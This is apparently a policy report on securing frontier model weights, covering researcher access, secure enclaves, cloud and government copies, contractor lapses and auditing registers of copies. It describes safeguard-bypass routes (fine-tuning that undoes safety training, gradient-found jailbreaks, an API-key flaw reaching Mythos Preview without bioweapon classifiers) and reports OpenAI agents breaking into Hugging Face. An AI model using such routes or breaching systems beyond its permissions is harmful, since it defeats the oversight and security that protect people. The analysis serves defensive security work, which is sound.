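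When researchers fine-tune a model through an interface, they upload examples, the developer's servers train on them, and the researchers query the result. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. The weights stay with the developer, but each experiment creates a derivative, often an adapter, which belongs in the register of copies. Anyone who can query that derivative may have access to something close to a helpful-only model.

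Researchers can use activations to train probes, which are small classifiers that try to read a property from the model's internal numbers. Studies using probes have found evidence that language models represent space and time internally. Activations also reveal the width of the layers that produce them, and large quantities may reveal more.

Gradients come in two kinds. A gradient with respect to the input shows how changing the prompt would change the answer, so it can help find prompts that break a model's safeguards. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using the gradients of open models to find such prompts, then trying them on the closed models. A gradient with respect to the weights contains one number for every weight, so it is as large as the model.

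A researcher who has the weights can do all of this without asking anyone. O'Brien and colleagues needed this freedom for the retraining attacks in *Deep Ignorance*, but they had trained those models themselves, whereas a developer that gives its weights to an outside researcher exposes the whole model.

The amount of data also differs greatly between levels. Suppose Model M has 100 layers, each producing 16,384 numbers per token, and a researcher runs 1,000 prompts of 500 tokens each.

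| What the researcher takes away | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Text | 2 MB |
| Probabilities of the 20 likeliest tokens at each position | 80 MB |
| Activations from one layer | 16 GB |
| Activations from all 100 layers | 1.6 TB |
| Gradient with respect to the weights, for a single prompt | 2 TB |
| M's weights | 2 TB |

These sizes don't measure how much of M an outsider could reconstruct, but they matter for limits on outgoing data, such as Anthropic's. A researcher who regularly takes away 1.6 terabytes of activations would need an exception, and a thief could use the same exception to get the weights out. It is safer to run the analysis where the model is hosted and send out only the result, such as a simple probe for one layer of M, which is about 66 kilobytes.

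A rule that only forbids sharing weights is a poor safeguard. Casper and colleagues point out that sharing a small subset of the weights would probably do little harm, while some other outputs might let a researcher reconstruct weights. They suggest letting the developer object to specific requests, with a process for settling disputes.

### The argument for white-box audits

Structured access means giving researchers more access than customers get, but less than a copy of the model. An early proposal, GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, suggested special logins for researchers and studies of how a model's behaviour changed during training, which need a series of old checkpoints. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) asked what access particular kinds of research need. Their principle was "minimal sufficient access", meaning enough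 for the research but no more.

Three months later, Casper and colleagues argued for deeper access. A language model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone can try, so black-box testers have to guess which ones matter, and even a thousand clean answers don't prove that there is no failure. Testers with access to gradients can search for failures directly, and fine-tuning can bring out abilities that safety training has hidden but not removed.

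They also argue that looking inside a model can provide evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a model changes its answers to please conservative or liberal users. Black-box tests can only collect examples of its answers. But if a classifier can't tell from the model's activations which political views the user mentioned, the model probably isn't using that information.

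That inference is weaker than it looks, because the classifier may be too crude to find information that is there. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect, that gradient searches are harder with text than with images, and that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive. Much of their evidence for stronger attacks comes from image classifiers. For language models, their argument is most persuasive when a model might contain something hidden or when someone might retrain it later.

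*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. Such access gives evidence about how the actual system behaves, works with any architecture and carries fewer risks than deeper access. This is compatible with the argument for white-box audits, since it leaves open which questions need deeper access. Black-box access is a useful starting point for an official who cares about weight security, and a researcher who wants more should have to explain why outputs aren't enough.

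According to Casper and colleagues, all publicly known outside audits of leading closed models as of January 2024 had relied on black-box access, with limited supporting information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) still describes access to model internals as "currently highly limited". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports solid academic agreement that deeper access allows more scrutiny, but it also reports that the secure infrastructure in place falls short of what is possible.

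It is hard to find out whether any outsider has held a copy of frontier weights. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write that many evaluators receive direct access to weights for work such as probing activations, but that these are mostly evaluators with deep relationships to the developer, such as its own employees. They know of no external evaluator that received an unencrypted copy of frontier weights to keep a benchmark secret. That doesn't rule out copies given for other purposes, so an official should ask the developer about those separately.

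### On-site work and remote execution

When researchers work in the developer's offices, the developer keeps custody and can supply the computers, supervise the work and check what leaves. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) compare this with patent lawsuits, where outside experts read source code on secured computers, take no copies and have every inspection logged. They argue that on-site work can be safer than remote deep access, which may expose credentials over the internet. Visitors may still overhear things or learn how engineers solve problems, so they also recommend vetting visitors and making them wait before joining a competitor.

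Working on site doesn't guarantee deep access. METR and Redwood Research went to OpenAI to investigate how its agents had broken into Hugging Face. They planned two days on site but needed six. They relied largely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to review about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. The analysis used roughly $400,000 in API credits. Yet they couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The visit shows that on-site work at a frontier company is practical, but it didn't test interpretability access.

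With remote execution, researchers have no direct access to the machine that runs the model. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes a public system of this kind for open-weight models. NNsight, a programming library, turns a researcher's experiment into an "intervention graph", a description of what to read or change inside the model. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) runs the graph on a copy of the model that it hosts. The host has custody of that copy, and researchers share its chips instead of each paying to run a very large model.

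For a closed model, this could greatly reduce the number of copies, since ten research groups could share one on the developer's servers instead of holding ten. NDIF's models are public, so its operators don't have to stop experiments from extracting the weights. The developer of a closed model would have to restrict what each experiment can return, because reading a weight matrix is an ordinary step in some interpretability research. Casper and colleagues describe how researchers could work under such restrictions by writing and debugging their code on a mock model that they can inspect freely, then submitting it to run on the real one.

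### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that keeps data encrypted in memory, so even the machine's owner can't read it. The chip signs a statement of which software is running, and the developer and the researcher each check it before sending anything. The developer can then send in weights and the researcher can send in questions without either seeing what the other sent.

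OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops the privacy software PySyft, first tried this with Anthropic and the UK institute in 2024. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the test used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's model, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's secrets. Agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took only 71 seconds of that. The software left the model's architecture visible, which didn't matter for GPT-2 but would for Claude.

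The first pilot with real secrets took place in August 2026. Google put Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite into an enclave on its own cloud. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) ran the first test with unpublished prompts from MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second with its own prompts. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the evaluators couldn't see the weights and Google couldn't see the prompts.

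This was a real advance for secret benchmarks, but it is weaker evidence about deep access. AVERI decrypted and judged the model's answers, so the evaluators worked with text, not activations. It was also a fairly easy test of protecting the weights, since they never left Google's cloud. The evaluators had to trust Google more than the design intends. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders couldn't inspect some of Google's code or reproduce the system's builds, and that Google's services signed and verified the statement about what was running. They put the slowdown below 5%, but cite a 2023 Nvidia article for the figure.

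M's size is another obstacle. The pilot used a single H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. At 16 bits, M's weights would fill the memory of 25 such chips, leaving no room for the computation. OpenMined warned in its 2024 account that in a larger cluster, the timing of messages between chips could leak information about the model.

A separate trial came closer to interpretability research. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes how Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, captured activations from GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion weights. The model ran in an enclave on eight H200 chips, and the encryption made it 33% to 38% slower. This account comes from Tinfoil, which supplied the enclave.

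That figure excludes a larger slowdown. Fast serving software records the operations for producing a token, then replays them for later tokens. Tools that copy out activations can't run during a replay, so they force the model to run step by step. In Tinfoil's timings, running step by step raised one measurement from 0.445 to 1.567 seconds before any encryption, and the enclave raised it to 2.168 seconds, making the full set-up almost five times slower than ordinary serving. That is tolerable for a research project but would be very expensive at a larger scale. Tinfoil expects that better software could recover some of the lost speed.

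GLM-5.1 is the best evidence on scale, but its weights were already public, so there was no risk of leaking them. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes an enclave that gives evaluators internal signals without raw weights and limits how much data can leave it. The underlying hardware is ready for production, according to the proposal, but developers would still have to build and test the layer that controls what researchers may see.

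### Using open models instead

Researchers can avoid the problem by downloading an open-weight model. They then have custody of the weights, can keep every activation and don't create another copy of a closed model. They still need hardware or a service like NDIF to run the open model. Open models are the obvious choice for developing methods, and the attacks that transferred to GPT-4 and Claude 2 show that some results carry over to closed models. But studying an open model can't establish whether a particular closed model has a hidden flaw.

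| Arrangement | Custody of the weights | What leaves the system | Main cost | Shown to work on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site work | Developer | Findings the developer has checked | Staff time, vetting and computing | Monitoring and incident reviews at frontier companies |
| Remote execution | Host of the model | Values the experiment requests | Hosting, and checks on outputs | Very large open-weight models |
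| Enclave, text only | Developer, if the hardware protects the memory | Answers or scores | Code review; less than 5% of speed, by Nvidia's figure | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Enclave with activations | Developer, if the hardware protects the memory | Approved internal signals | 33–38% from encryption, plus slower tools | GLM-5.1, with public weights |
| Open-weight model | Researcher | Anything the researcher wants | Hardware or shared hosting | Open models of any size |

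### Developers' own interpretability teams

Employees can usually get an ordinary copy. It may be separate from the copies that serve customers because researchers need to run the model step by step. If a developer's serving software works like the software Tinfoil tested, its interpretability researchers can't just observe the production servers and need another running copy in a slower configuration, probably on a research cluster.

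The rules for a research cluster may be looser than those for production. A production server runs the same approved program all day, while researchers constantly write new programs that run next to decrypted weights. Having a colleague approve each one would soon become impractical. At 28 minutes each, the time OpenMined measured, twenty experiments would take more than nine hours.

Some developer statements bear indirectly on these clusters. Meta has said that strict limits on weight access are incompatible with actively developing its most dangerous models. Anthropic separates its more sensitive networks from less sensitive ones, so an official could ask which side the interpretability machines are on. AI agents also increasingly write and run the experiments. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI requires isolation for jobs that execute model-written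 code, while Anthropic says that only some of its internal agents run in sandboxes. An agent's interpretability experiment should therefore be isolated at OpenAI, but at Anthropic this may depend on which agent wrote it.

A developer could give its own staff the kind of remote execution proposed for outsiders. One service would hold the research copy, and employees would submit experiments without being able to copy the weights. Automatic limits on output could replace most approvals by colleagues. Some researchers, particularly those who modify the serving software, would lose flexibility and might still need direct access. But the developer would have fewer copies to register and fewer people with custody of them.

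Charnock and colleagues recommend giving embedded evaluators the same access as employees who do similar work, and *Model access for third-parties* argues for closing the gap between insiders and outsiders more generally. If employees can copy weights to a project folder, equal access would let outsiders do the same. It would be better to tighten employees' access before extending it to outsiders.

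### Choosing the least exposing arrangement

The choice of access should start from the result the researcher needs, because that determines which outputs have to leave the system. It also depends on whether an open model would be enough and whether the researcher needs to keep anything secret from the developer. A researcher with no secrets can work on the developer's servers and avoid the cost of an enclave.

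Suppose a university group wants to test whether its method for training a probe to detect when a model knowingly gives a false answer works on M. The group can develop the method on an open-weight model, then submit the code to run on M. The code reads activations from one layer at the last token of each of 1,000 prompts, trains the probe on the developer's server and returns 1,000 scores. At 4 bytes each, the scores take up 4 kilobytes, while the activations take up 33 megabytes. The prompts aren't secret, so remote execution is enough. If the developer already runs a research copy of M, the project doesn't add another copy.

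Suppose a biosecurity group wants to know whether fine-tuning could restore dangerous knowledge that M's developer tried to remove. The group has to test M itself and wants to keep its questions secret. The developer can train an adapter on its own servers, using material both sides have agreed on, and then load the adapter and a 4-bit copy of M into an enclave. The group sends encrypted questions to the enclave, which releases only a score because the answers could be dangerous. The copy takes up half a terabyte, which would fit in the memory of eight H200 chips, the same number that ran GLM-5.1. Both the adapter and the enclave copy belong in the register until the developer deletes them.

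None of the pilots combined a closed model of M's size with a fine-tuned adapter and secret questions, so the developer might reasonably decide that the enclave isn't ready. The group could then send its questions to an ordinary endpoint under a contract that forbids logging. This puts the questions at risk instead of the weights, and the group can write new questions if the old ones leak.

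## Copies at cloud hosts, contractors and government customers

Every data centre that serves a model has to hold a copy of its weights, whereas outside researchers can mostly work without one. Much of the hardware in these data centres belongs to someone other than the developer, because serving millions of people takes more chips than most AI companies own, and large customers like to buy a model from the cloud company that already stores their data.

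### Where Claude runs

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed the "surfaces" on which it offered each group of models. Its main commercial models and their predecessors were on Anthropic's direct service, Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex and Microsoft's Azure. Models that Anthropic or its customers had fine-tuned were on the direct service and Bedrock. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, was only on the Secret and Top Secret clouds that Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs for classified work.

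A surface is where customers reach a model, and the weights may be elsewhere. For example, Microsoft could sell Claude through Azure and forward each request to machines that another company runs. Anthropic's direct service may not run on Anthropic's own machines either. The controls Anthropic describes for model weights include hourly logins for privileged cloud accounts and restrictions that use a cloud provider's tools, so it evidently rents at least part of its environment.

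Someone who works for a host may have physical, administrative or authorised access, and one doesn't imply the others. Physical access means being able to touch the machine, as a technician does when replacing a failed disk. Administrative access means controlling the software the model runs on, such as the accounts, the network and the program that divides a machine among customers. Authorised access means having the developer's permission to reach the weights.

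In the table, the last three columns are inferences from who normally owns and runs such machines.

| Surface, February 2026 | Claude models | Physical access | Administrative access | Authorised access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's direct service | Main, older and fine-tuned models | The data centre's owner | Anthropic, and the host of any rented machines | Approved Anthropic staff, perhaps others |
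| Bedrock | Main, older and fine-tuned models | Amazon | Amazon, perhaps with Anthropic | Not public |
| Vertex | Main and older models | Google | Google, perhaps with Anthropic | Not public |
| Azure | Main and older models | Microsoft, if the weights are there | Microsoft, if the weights are there | Not public |
| AWS Secret and Top Secret clouds | Claude Gov | Amazon staff with clearances | Probably the same | Not public |

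Google owns both Gemini and the cloud that serves it, so its data centre technicians work for the developer, and a claim about "our staff" could cover them. OpenAI relies on other companies' data centres, including Microsoft's, so an official should ask OpenAI the same questions they would ask Anthropic.

Cloud hosts also make copies that no one at the developer individually approves. Suppose the developer of Model M uploads a 4-bit file to two hosts. Each host stores the file in four regions and keeps one backup per region, which makes 16 stored files. If 50 groups of chips serve the model in each region, another 400 copies are in memory. A rule that a second employee must approve access to the weights may have applied only twice, once for each upload.

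Customers can also create derivatives. Fine-tuning a Claude model through Bedrock probably creates an adapter or a new set of weights on Amazon's machines, and no Anthropic employee has to be involved. The risk from these files was low in February because none started from a model that needed Anthropic's stricter protections, but a register that lists only what Anthropic uploaded would omit them.

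If M's developer retires the model, it can move its own copy to an archive, but each host has to delete its stored files and backups. The developer will usually have to rely on each host's statement that it has done so.

### Are cloud staff insiders?

Amazon, Google and Microsoft have physical access to Claude, and they also compete with Anthropic by developing their own AI models. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued in a post there titled *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that this put Anthropic in breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The dispute was about version 2.2 of the policy, which was in force from May 2025 to February 2026.

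Habryka argued that weights are at most as secure as the machines they run on. Anthropic had committed to withstanding corporate espionage teams, and Habryka thought this included teams at the companies hosting Claude, though he granted that the wording was slightly ambiguous. He argued that Anthropic probably couldn't withstand such a team, so it was probably not meeting its commitment.

In the scenario behind the argument, a senior Amazon executive who wants a copy of Claude goes to a server running it and tampers with the hardware to read the decrypted weights from memory. Habryka held that an ordinary cloud data centre isn't built to stop someone with that much control over the building. Another commenter replied that, as they understood it, the weights run in locked-down hardware that receives keys only when needed, inside buildings already designed to limit what dishonest staff can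 do, and asked which attack would get past all of this.

Much of the disagreement was about what "insider" means. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but when version 2.2 took effect, the company widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders (Anthropic, 2026). If a host's staff count as insiders, the commitment no longer covered threats from some of them. Habryka thought counting them was too broad a use of the word, since people normally use it for a company's own employees and perhaps its contractors.

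The policy gives him some support. It required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard even in a partner's environment with different safeguards, and it would be odd to then exempt the people who run that environment.

Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who co-wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), disagreed with Habryka's account. He said the standard covers attacks by partner employees who have physical access to the machines but no authorised access to the weights. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them, though he said the decision wasn't his and he didn't know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls. He also said Anthropic would still treat theft of the weights by an attacker the standard excludes as a security incident.

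Karnofsky and Habryka agree that the standard covers the technician who replaces disks, and presumably also the executive in Habryka's scenario, if Anthropic has never authorised that person to access the weights. They disagree about whether the protection works. Karnofsky relied on an impression and Habryka on how clouds usually operate, and neither gave evidence about the actual machines.

Karnofsky and Habryka also differ over host staff who have authorised access. Karnofsky's reading leaves them out, because Anthropic defines sophisticated insiders by their access to systems that process weights. Habryka worried that this could exempt hundreds of people outside Anthropic, though he acknowledged it might be only tens. He suggested distinguishing permission to use the weights from permission to move them to a new machine. That distinction is useful for an access claim because a host's engineer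 may need to restart a server that loads Claude, but rarely needs to copy the weights to another machine.

Karnofsky's reading is workable, but outsiders can't judge how much it exempts without knowing how many people at each host have authorised access and how many of them can copy the weights out. Anthropic could publish both numbers without helping an attacker much. If, for example, four people had access and none could copy the weights out, most of Habryka's worry about the exclusion would disappear, though his worry about physical attacks would remain.

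Anthropic has since replaced version 2.2, so whether it complied with that version is mainly of historical interest. How secure the weights are in practice matters more now because the models are stronger. In a review of the August 2026 risk report, thezvi points out that Anthropic's weight security was still at the ASL-3 level even though a theft of Model 2 would be extremely bad.

Some controls work on rented machines without much help from the host. Anthropic's non-binding list of planned safeguards from October 2024 includes planting fake model weights that raise an alarm when someone accesses them. These could catch a curious cloud administrator as easily as an Anthropic employee. The list also includes sweeping premises for listening devices and intruders. Anthropic can do that in its own offices, but it would need Amazon's permission to do it in Amazon's data centres.

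### Copies for governments

Developers can see less of what happens to weights used for classified work. Claude Gov has extra training for national security use, partly so that it refuses fewer requests that may be relevant to that work. In February 2026 its most capable version was based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, not on Opus 4.6, the strongest model Anthropic then sold. Every user needed at least a Secret clearance and had to work from an accredited network. Anthropic wrote that "we do not currently monitor usage".

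A clearance requirement is a strong control on who can use the model, probably stronger than any that an ordinary business customer faces. But the government grants the clearances and Amazon runs the machines, so Anthropic is reporting other organisations' controls. Anthropic's central monitoring probably gets few logs from a Top Secret network, and most of its employees presumably couldn't access that network to check. The weights may well be safer there than in a commercial data centre, but Anthropic knows less about them.

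Anthropic had evaluated the alignment of the Sonnet 4.5 version of Claude Gov and found it roughly in line with the ordinary model's. It listed the alignment of the other Claude Gov versions as unknown. "Claude Gov" is the name of several sets of weights, each with fewer refusals than the model it came from, so a list of copies needs more than one entry for it.

These facts date from February, and a new contract or model could change any of them. Before relying on them, an official should get a dated statement of which model versions are on which networks and whether anyone now monitors how those models are used.

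Other arrangements put the weights on hardware at the customer's own site. OpenAI has installed model weights at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, and Google offers Gemini on hardware that a government can keep disconnected from outside networks. Isolation makes remote theft much harder, but it also means the developer can't remotely update the model or switch it off after finding a dangerous flaw. To update it, someone has to bring in a new file, and the old one may stay on a disk or in a backup.

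In a case like this, a claim that only the developer's staff can access the weights would be false, even if the site were more secure than anywhere else the weights had been stored.

### What a developer can still promise

A developer that has handed over a copy can still state exactly which version it delivered, when and to whom, and give the file's hash. It can also state the terms of the contract, which may forbid further copying, require the recipient to report a breach, and set a date for deletion. It can promise that its own staff will follow its approval rule for any work they do on the copy.

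It can't promise what the recipient's staff will do. At a commercial host it may have the right to inspect records or to commission an audit, and then it can report what the audit found and when. On a classified network it may have to accept a short assurance from a government official. M's developer could reflect these differences in its claim:

> We store Model M on our own systems, at two cloud hosts and at one government site. Our staff need a second person's approval to reach the weights at any of these locations. Twelve people at the hosts can also reach the weights, according to lists we checked in March. The government controls access at its site, and we do not monitor use there.

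This is less reassuring than "access is limited to authorised staff", but someone is responsible for each sentence. An official can ask the developer for the approval records, the hosts for the lists and the government for its own rules. If a government customer doesn't want the developer to disclose that the site exists, the developer could tell a regulator in confidence and say in the public version that it leaves out some copies for security reasons.

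The claim should also state the limits of a contract. If a host's employee copies M in breach of it, the developer can sue, but a lawsuit doesn't get the weights back. Commercial incentives help more, because a cloud company that stole a customer's model would risk losing its other customers. That is good reason to think the company's leadership is unlikely to approve a theft, but little reason to think that a dishonest administrator won't steal the model alone.

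### Contractors who reached Mythos Preview

Contractors have been a weak point in Anthropic's control of endpoint access. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that a Discord group used Mythos Preview in April 2026 through access that Anthropic had given a third-party contractor, and describes this as perhaps the most significant of several lapses that spring. In March, a misconfigured content system had made information about the model public early, and Anthropic had accidentally exposed Claude Code's source code. None of these lapses released any weights.

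Anthropic disclosed another case in its August report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key and used models outside their assigned work. One of the models was Mythos Preview, running without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. The route was open for several weeks and gave access to Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip in April 2026, contained it within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day.

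It is safer to count the two cases as separate unless Anthropic confirms that they were one event. Both involved a contractor and the same model in the same month, but the Discord group reportedly guessed a web address, while the data labellers obtained a key.

Anthropic reports that in the API key case nobody took weights or breached its core networks. This is believable, since a key gives only endpoint access. But a simple script that saved one transcript every two minutes would collect 10,000 in two weeks, the number in Anthropic's definition of a successful distillation attack. thezvi considers distillation by far the biggest worry in this case. Anthropic reviewed the logs, and thezvi agrees with it that the contractors are unlikely to have used the model for biological weapons.

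Its response was quick, but those 90 minutes began only when the tip arrived. If the tip had come a month later, Mythos Preview would presumably have been exposed for a month longer.

### Eleven months without biological classifiers

The larger failure was on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where people converse with models and rate their answers for training. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers did not run on any of this traffic. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations.

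The cause was a software flag meant for internal use, which switched off the blocking and also stopped the classifiers' warnings from reaching anyone who might review them. Outside vendors had vetted the workers, and many vendors' screening couldn't have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers that Anthropic plans for. Anthropic concedes that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job with a vendor, for example in red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave).

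Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the workers had written, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from red-teaming exercises and 62 from elsewhere. Staff read all 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations with possible harmful uses but no clearly concerning misuse.

The review is fairly reassuring about the 62 but weaker on red-teaming. Red-teamers are supposed to ask for dangerous things, so an attacker in that job would have looked normal. If four of the 378 transcripts had come from an attacker, a random sample of 30 would have missed all four about 72% of the time. Reading the other 348 would not have taken long. The review also looked for biological content, so it could not show whether anyone had been collecting answers to train another model.

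Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. It still revised its February rating of the risk from "very low" to "low", and admitted that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". That report's appendix listed Bedrock, Vertex and the classified clouds, but not these platforms.

None of the 50,000 people had custody of weights, so the gap doesn't contradict a claim that Anthropic restricts access to the weight files, but it casts doubt on any claim that depends on the word "internal". For eleven months, Anthropic's software treated tens of thousands of outside workers as internal users, and a public inventory published in that period missed the place where they worked. Anthropic concluded that similar problems it doesn't know about had become more likely.

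Collecting human feedback can also add copies. Developers often want contractors to rate a model that is still in training, which requires a server to keep a checkpoint loaded for as long as the contractors use it. If M's developer marks that server "internal" because customers can't reach it, its register may look complete but omit who can query the checkpoint. An official who reads that access is limited to "internal users" should ask whether that includes data labellers at a vendor.

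## Checking that the list of copies is complete

An auditor who receives a register of Model M's copies has to find out whether the listed copies have the controls that the developer claims, and whether any copies are missing from the register. The auditor can answer only the first question by taking a random sample from the register.

### What a random sample shows

Suppose the register lists 1,000 copies and 1% of them lack a control, such as encryption. Each random check has a 99% chance of finding an encrypted copy, so the chance that all of 300 checks do is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The auditor therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one unencrypted copy, or about 97% if they never check the same copy twice.

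If all 300 sampled copies pass, the auditor can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of the listed copies are unencrypted, but that could still mean nine copies. If only one is unencrypted, the sample has a 30% chance of including it, which isn't good enough if that copy is the helpful-only variant. It makes sense to check every copy of the riskiest variants and sample the rest.

If researchers' project folders also hold 20 copies that nobody registered, the auditor cannot draw any of them, even by checking all 1,000 entries in the register. The unlisted copies are probably also less well protected, since controls such as two-party approval depend on labels. If 5 of the listed copies and all 20 unlisted ones lack the control, the true failure rate is about 2.5%, or about five times the 0.5% rate among listed copies.

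To find copies missing from the register, the auditor has to start from something other than the register. People who check warehouse stock pick items from the stock list and look for them on the shelves, then pick items from the shelves and look for them on the list. In the same way, an auditor could pick storage folders at random, look for weights in them and check whether any weights found are in the register.

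This works only for storage that the auditor knows about, so the auditor needs a complete list of machines instead of a complete list of files. A list of machines is somewhat easier to check, because machines take up space and somebody has to pay for them.

### Building other lists

The developer already keeps several records for other purposes, and each can produce a separate list of copies. Storage scans search disks for large files. The scheduler that assigns jobs to chips records which checkpoint each training job started from and where it saved the result. Serving configurations specify which file each server loads. Cloud bills show which accounts pay for storage, and partners such as cloud hosts can report what they hold. The developer can also ask its staff which copies they have made.

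| Source | Copies it finds well | Copies it misses | Would it find a 4 GB adapter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage scan | Large files on connected disks | Files on offline disks, and files below the size limit | Only with a very low limit |
| Training-job records | Checkpoints and fine-tuned variants | Plain copies, merges, and jobs run outside the scheduler | Yes, if the scheduler ran the job |
| Serving configurations | Anything a server loads, including for internal users | Backups, archives and other idle files | Only while a server uses it |
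| Cloud bills | Storage in accounts that nobody scans | Anything on the developer's own hardware or a partner's account | No |
| Partners' reports | Copies at hosts, evaluators and government sites | Copies the partner has forgotten or may not discuss | Only if the partner tracks adapters |
| Questions to staff | Copies on laptops and in personal folders | Copies whose makers have left or forgotten | Often |

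Small derivatives are the hardest to find. A scan for files over 100 gigabytes would find M's full checkpoints and its half-terabyte serving file, but not the 50-gigabyte student or the adapter. The scan can also miss a large model, because software often splits the weights across many files. If M's 2 terabytes are in 400 files of 5 gigabytes each, none reaches the limit.

A better scan would add up the sizes of the files in each folder and read the start of each file, where common weight formats list the matrices and their dimensions. M's large matrices and their adapters share a dimension of 16,384, so the scan can search for that number in files of any size. This search will also flag unrelated models of the same width and miss students with different dimensions.

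Storage bills don't help find small files. At an illustrative $20 per terabyte per month, a full checkpoint costs $280 a month and would stand out in a small research account, but the student model costs $1 and the adapter 8 cents.

Training-job records cover small files much better than storage scans do, since a job that makes an adapter leaves the same kind of record as one that makes a full model. But they miss copies that people make without training, because an engineer can average two models or duplicate a file without using the scheduler. Job records and storage scans therefore work well together, and serving configurations add the copies behind internal products. A list built from all three sources might have drawn Anthropic's attention to the human-feedback platforms that its February inventory overlooked.

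If the developer sends a host a list of eight files to confirm, the host will probably look for only those eight. It is better to ask the host for its own list first and then compare it with the register.

Once it has the lists, the developer can reconcile them with the register in five steps:

1. Set one date and time for every list, since copies come and go. For serving copies in memory, record the stored file and the machines that load it.
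2. Match files by hash. For those that don't match, compare sizes, matrix dimensions and job numbers.
3. Look into each register entry that no search found. Someone may have deleted or moved the file, or the disk may be offline or missing.
4. Identify each file that a search found but the register lacks, using job records or a comparison of weights, and add it.
5. Find out how each unregistered copy came about, and look for others made the same way.

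The last step is easy to skip, but a copy missing from the list usually comes from a process that makes copies without registering them. If one researcher's script saves a backup to a personal folder, colleagues who borrowed the script have backups too.

Names are a poor way to match entries because the same model can have more than one. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes a November 2026 METR report that covers unreleased models called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. METR understands that Anthropic uses different codenames for them internally. The report also mentions an unreleased model from 2022. If its weights still exist, they belong in the register too.

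Searching for copies also creates security risks. Attackers would want access to an account that can read every disk, and a thief could use the finished register to locate the copies. The scanner should therefore report only names, sizes, dimensions and hashes, and few people should be able to see the combined list.

### Estimating how many copies every search missed

Comparing two searches can give an estimate of how many copies both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They mark the fish from one catch, release them and see how many marked fish turn up in the next.

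Say a storage scan finds 900 copies of M, a search based on job records finds 800, and 720 are in both. The second search found 720 of the first search's 900 copies, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all copies, its 800 must be 80% of the total, so about 1,000 exist. The same figure comes from multiplying the two counts and dividing by the overlap:

900 × 800 / 720 = 1,000

Together, the searches found 900 + 800 − 720 = 980 different copies, so both missed about 20. Chance affects the overlap, and a standard formula for the error gives a range of about 10 to 30 missed copies. The estimate can help the developer decide whether a third search is worth the effort, but it doesn't show where the missing copies are.

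The calculation assumes that the searches are independent, meaning that whether one search finds a copy doesn't affect the chance that the other does. But some copies are easier for both searches to find. Both will probably find a large, well-labelled file in a shared folder and miss an adapter on a laptop. This makes the overlap too big and the estimate of the total number of copies too low.

In the extreme case, M has another 300 small derivatives and both searches ignore small files. The counts are still 900, 800 and 720, so the estimate is still 1,000. But the true total is 1,300, and 320 copies are missing from both lists.

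If the searches find some small files, the developer can reduce the error by estimating large and small files separately. In this invented example, the first search finds 95% of the large files and 20% of the small ones, and the second finds 90% and 10%.

| | Large files | Small derivatives | All files in one calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies that exist | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| First search finds | 760 | 40 | 800 |
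| Second search finds | 720 | 20 | 740 |
| Both find | 684 | 4 | 688 |
| Estimated total | 800 | 200 | 860 |

The single calculation misses 140 copies, while the separate ones add up to the right total. But the estimate for small files depends on an overlap of only four, so one or two more matches would change it a lot. With no overlap, the formula would divide by zero.

Dependence between the searches can also make the estimate too high. If one search mostly covers the developer's clusters and the other mostly covers cloud hosts, few copies will be on both lists. If the overlap in the first example were 600 instead of 720, the estimate would be 1,200. Matching copies by name also raises the estimate when one file has two names, as does running the searches a week apart while staff create and delete copies.

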